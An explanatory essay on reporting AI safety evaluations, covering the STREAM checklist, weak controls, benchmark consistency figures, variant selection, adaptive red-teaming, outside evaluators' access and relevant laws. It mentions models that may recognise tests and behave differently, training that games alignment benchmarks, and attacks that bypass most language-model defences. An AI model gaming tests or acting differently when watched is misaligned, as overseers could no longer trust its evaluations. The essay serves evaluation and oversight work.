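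In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that covers most of this. They consulted 23 experts and wrote it for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, reports should also state which scores would show that a model has the dangerous ability and which would rule it out. A report should also state what evidence would overturn its conclusion, and whether the developer wrote that down before seeing the results. Otherwise the developer can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the score.

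Thresholds can leave a lot of room for judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under STREAM, a report should describe notable disagreements like this one.

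### Scores of strong and weak systems

The entropy scores of image ciphers could be interpreted only by comparing them with the average for random images. AI evaluators rarely have a system they know is strong, but they can score answers written by experts for comparison. Under STREAM, a report gives the scores of people who took the same test, or explains why it can't and offers another comparison.

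The STREAM checklist has no item for a known-weak control, but it should, because the null models beat real chatbots. For a safety test, the developer could use two controls: the same model before its safety training, and a program that refuses every request. If either control scores about as well as the finished model, the test can't support the claim.

A test of easy questions shows how much this can matter. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models. If a model was right c times out of six, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all right is

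P(all four right) = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One wrong answer in six cuts this from 100% to 33%, and two cut it to 7%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 tries right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
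| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest score on a single try, so it can serve as a weak control. It scored 98.8% when one success in 16 tries was enough, almost the same as the best model. If a developer reported only that figure, readers could not tell how the models differ.

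### Uncertainty and worst results

The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 tries right only 86% of the time on average. The lower figure matters more to someone who wants to automate a routine job and can't check every result.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on a few questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions where its answers varied. Running a question again can reveal inconsistent answers but not errors the model makes every time, so a report should give both kinds of error.

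These percentages don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one older model had failed it, and the panel of older models grew to seven. Only one of the seven came from OpenAI, so questions that only Google's or Anthropic's models fail were more likely to be included. This may have helped OpenAI's models take the top two places. There is also no human figure to compare with the 86%. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

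An average over different kinds of task can also hide a weak area. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 tries right in 83.3% of the families on mathematics and following rules, but only 62.4% of those on reading images. A safety report should therefore give the result for the worst category of harm.

Every figure also needs a margin of error, and the usual one is often too narrow. Asking a model 100 questions ten times is less informative than asking it 1,000 different questions once, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. NIST's 2026 publication on benchmark statistics, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI system. This method can estimate how a system would do on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

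Some uncertainty comes from the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an example. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR published all of these, so readers can see that the data are compatible with even a small acceleration.

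### Selection and held-out results

A report should state how many variants the developer tested, how it chose among them, and the average score as well as the best. Readers can then estimate how much of the winning score is luck. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study of private testing on Chatbot Arena and warn that something similar could happen with safety tests. Their checklist omits the number of variants, which is probably the most useful item to add because developers could supply it with almost no effort.

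The developer should also say whether it trained the model on anything resembling the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

If the developer trained on material similar to the original test, the report should lead with the held-out score. It should also state who wrote the held-out test, how it differs from the original, and how often the developer has already used it.

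### Adaptive testing by outsiders

Researchers who work on image classifiers (programs that label pictures) learned the value of adaptive testing from repeated failures. Changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Many researchers published defences against such changes and reported that the defences withstood the usual attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), using attacks adapted to each design. They defeated six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found all 13 much weaker than their designers had reported. Most of the designers had run adaptive tests of their own, but not thoroughly enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and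 colleagues re-tested 12 defences for language models and got past most of them in over 90% of attempts.

Designers have good reasons to test their own work, but they want it to pass and may stop looking for flaws too soon. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation". The 2020 results suggest that a report should treat a developer's own adaptive tests as weaker evidence than an outsider's.

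If experts tested the model, the report should say how many took part, how long they had, what they knew about the safeguards, and how many of their attempts succeeded. Two people who fail to break a safeguard in an afternoon have shown very little. The report shouldn't explain how the successful attempts worked if others could copy them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

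### Test recognition and failures in use

The most informative entry on test recognition compares how often the model showed signs of recognising the test with how often the same signs appear in ordinary use. The report should also give results separately for runs with and without those signs. If a developer can change what the model believes about the situation, as AISI tried to do in its replay, the report should include the effect on the model's behaviour.

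Failures found in use are a check on everything else. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars with software that detected official test conditions and cut emissions only then. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

For AI models, "in use" has to include use inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the most serious risks may arise long before a model's release, when staff are already using it. A report published on release day can therefore include several weeks of internal failures, and the developer should update it as customers find more. The number of failures means little without the number of sessions checked and an explanation of how those sessions were chosen.

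### An invented example

Suppose a developer's report on a chatbot called Heron contains the line "99% safe responses". Heron is invented, and so are all the figures below. A full entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 2.1 usually refuses plainly worded harmful requests, made in English and in a single message, with the standard filter on. |
| Main result | 99.0% of responses were safe (95% interval 98.5% to 99.5%), from 1,000 requests with five runs each. |
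| Worst results | 94.0% were safe in the worst category, fraud. Heron gave five safe responses to 98.0% of requests, and to 89% of those about fraud. |
| Strong comparison | The automatic judge passed 99.8% of safe answers written by specialists. |
| Weak controls | Heron before safety training scored 41%. A program that refuses everything scored 100% but answered none of 500 harmless requests. Heron answered 96% of them. |
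| Selection | The developer trained Heron on similar requests and used this test to choose among 14 variants, which averaged 98.3%. |
| Held-out result | 96.5% safe (94.2% to 97.9%) on 400 new requests from an outside team, used once. The developer had said that it would delay release if the score fell below 95%. |
| Adaptive testing | Eight outsiders who knew how the safeguards worked had 40 hours each. They obtained harmful answers in seven of ten categories. |
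| Test recognition | Heron's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 22% of runs, against 0.5% of ordinary conversations. It gave safe responses in 99.6% of those runs and 98.8% of the others. |
| Failures in use | Reviewers found nine unsafe responses in 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from an eight-week trial. |

The figure to quote from this entry is 96.5%, because the developer had used the other test to train and choose Heron. A score of 96.5% means three and a half times as many unsafe responses as a score of 99%. The held-out score passed the 95% threshold, but its margin of error extends below 95%, so a cautious developer would test more requests before deciding.

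The adaptive tests change the conclusion most. Heron seems reasonably good at refusing people who make a harmful request once and then give up. A determined person who knows the safeguards can still get harmful answers in most categories, which readers could not have learned from "99% safe responses".

Heron's developer can't directly compare the nine failures in use with the other results, because most of the 20,000 conversations probably contained no harmful request. To make them comparable, it would need to estimate how many conversations contained one.

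### What standards and laws require

None of the main standards and laws covers all eight items. STREAM comes closest on the details of a single test, but it is voluntary and applies only to chemical and biological risk benchmarks. NIST's guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, is broader. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026, and described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and offers findings on how reliable agents are.

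Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws that apply to the largest developers.

| Rule | Status | Main provisions on evaluation and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary | Detailed results, with uncertainty, comparisons and conditions that would overturn the conclusion |
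| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary | Practices for running automated benchmarks and reporting their results |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | A full report to the EU's AI Office; a public summary where necessary; independent outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework; a summary of risk assessments for new models and of outsiders' part in them; incident reports within 15 days |
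| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A public safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU code has the strictest requirements for outside evaluation, but the regulator sees much more than the public does. Under California's law, readers get a summary and learn whether outsiders took part. A developer could probably comply without saying how many variants it tried or what a weak control would have scored.

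*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer whose framework has weak tests could still pass.

Guidance on benchmarks also tends to leave out attempts to break a system. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. These limits are reasonable for a document about automated benchmarks, but a developer could follow all of its guidance without anyone seriously trying to break the system.

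### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can check some of these disclosures if the developer lets them see enough and publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

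On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal.

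| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in set categories, and METR may criticise them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
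| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | One report; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes Anthropic's examples of what it can have removed, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

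*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual restriction on Apollo's team, which can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that view, saying that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

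OpenAI's arrangement with METR covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its findings may be useful but give the public little check on OpenAI.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first large report on Anthropic, says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader allowance than the categories it described in October. The work began in August, so the narrower October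 terms may apply only to later reports.

METR said what it had left out and listed the important gaps in a table. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know where they are relying on METR's judgement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Without this right, an evaluator's report could mislead readers more than having no outside report, because they would assume that the evaluator had seen and said everything important.

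Money can also affect an evaluator's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A report should therefore state who funds the evaluator, along with the evaluator's access and publication rights.

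### Spoiled tests, slow tests and box-ticking

Developers can publish most of the eight disclosures without spoiling the test, because details such as the number of variants a developer tried or the score of a weak control reveal nothing about the questions. Developers can reasonably object to publishing the questions themselves, since these may end up in training data.

When readers need to see questions, a sample is usually enough. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. They work at Google, which also makes some of the models on their leaderboard, so rival developers have to trust Google to keep the private questions out of its own training. A neutral organisation could hold those questions instead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST tests models on data they haven't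 seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

The objection that outside testing is slow is stronger. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two years' work for one person. Developers release models much faster than that. Of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison, 16 came out in the roughly four months between the end of their data collection in late July and the publication of their paper.

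Outsiders therefore can't study every model in depth before release. They can examine things that change more slowly, such as the training process, the monitoring and the tests themselves, and then check new models more quickly. If nobody has done the adaptive testing yet, a report can say so. STREAM also includes an item for how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, so readers could see when a company had rushed.

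Access doesn't guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

A checklist can become a target. Designers of image ciphers could complete all 20 points on one published list without anyone trying to break their cipher, and an AI developer could complete all eight items here with a weak held-out test and a friendly outsider. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not of the tests. They also show how to use it to grade reports. The grades help readers find gaps, but if readers started ranking companies by them, developers would have a new score to maximise.

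Reports should give quantities and results wherever a simple "yes" would be easy to obtain. A developer that spent an hour on adaptive testing can truthfully say it did some, but it can't report 320 hours without lying. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so such a lie could have legal consequences.

Outsiders can also start from the developer's claim instead of the list. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. If evaluators chose their own checks and didn't tell the developer in advance, a well-completed form would be less likely to satisfy them. This works only if the claims are precise enough to be proved wrong, and Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could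 cleanly verify or falsify.
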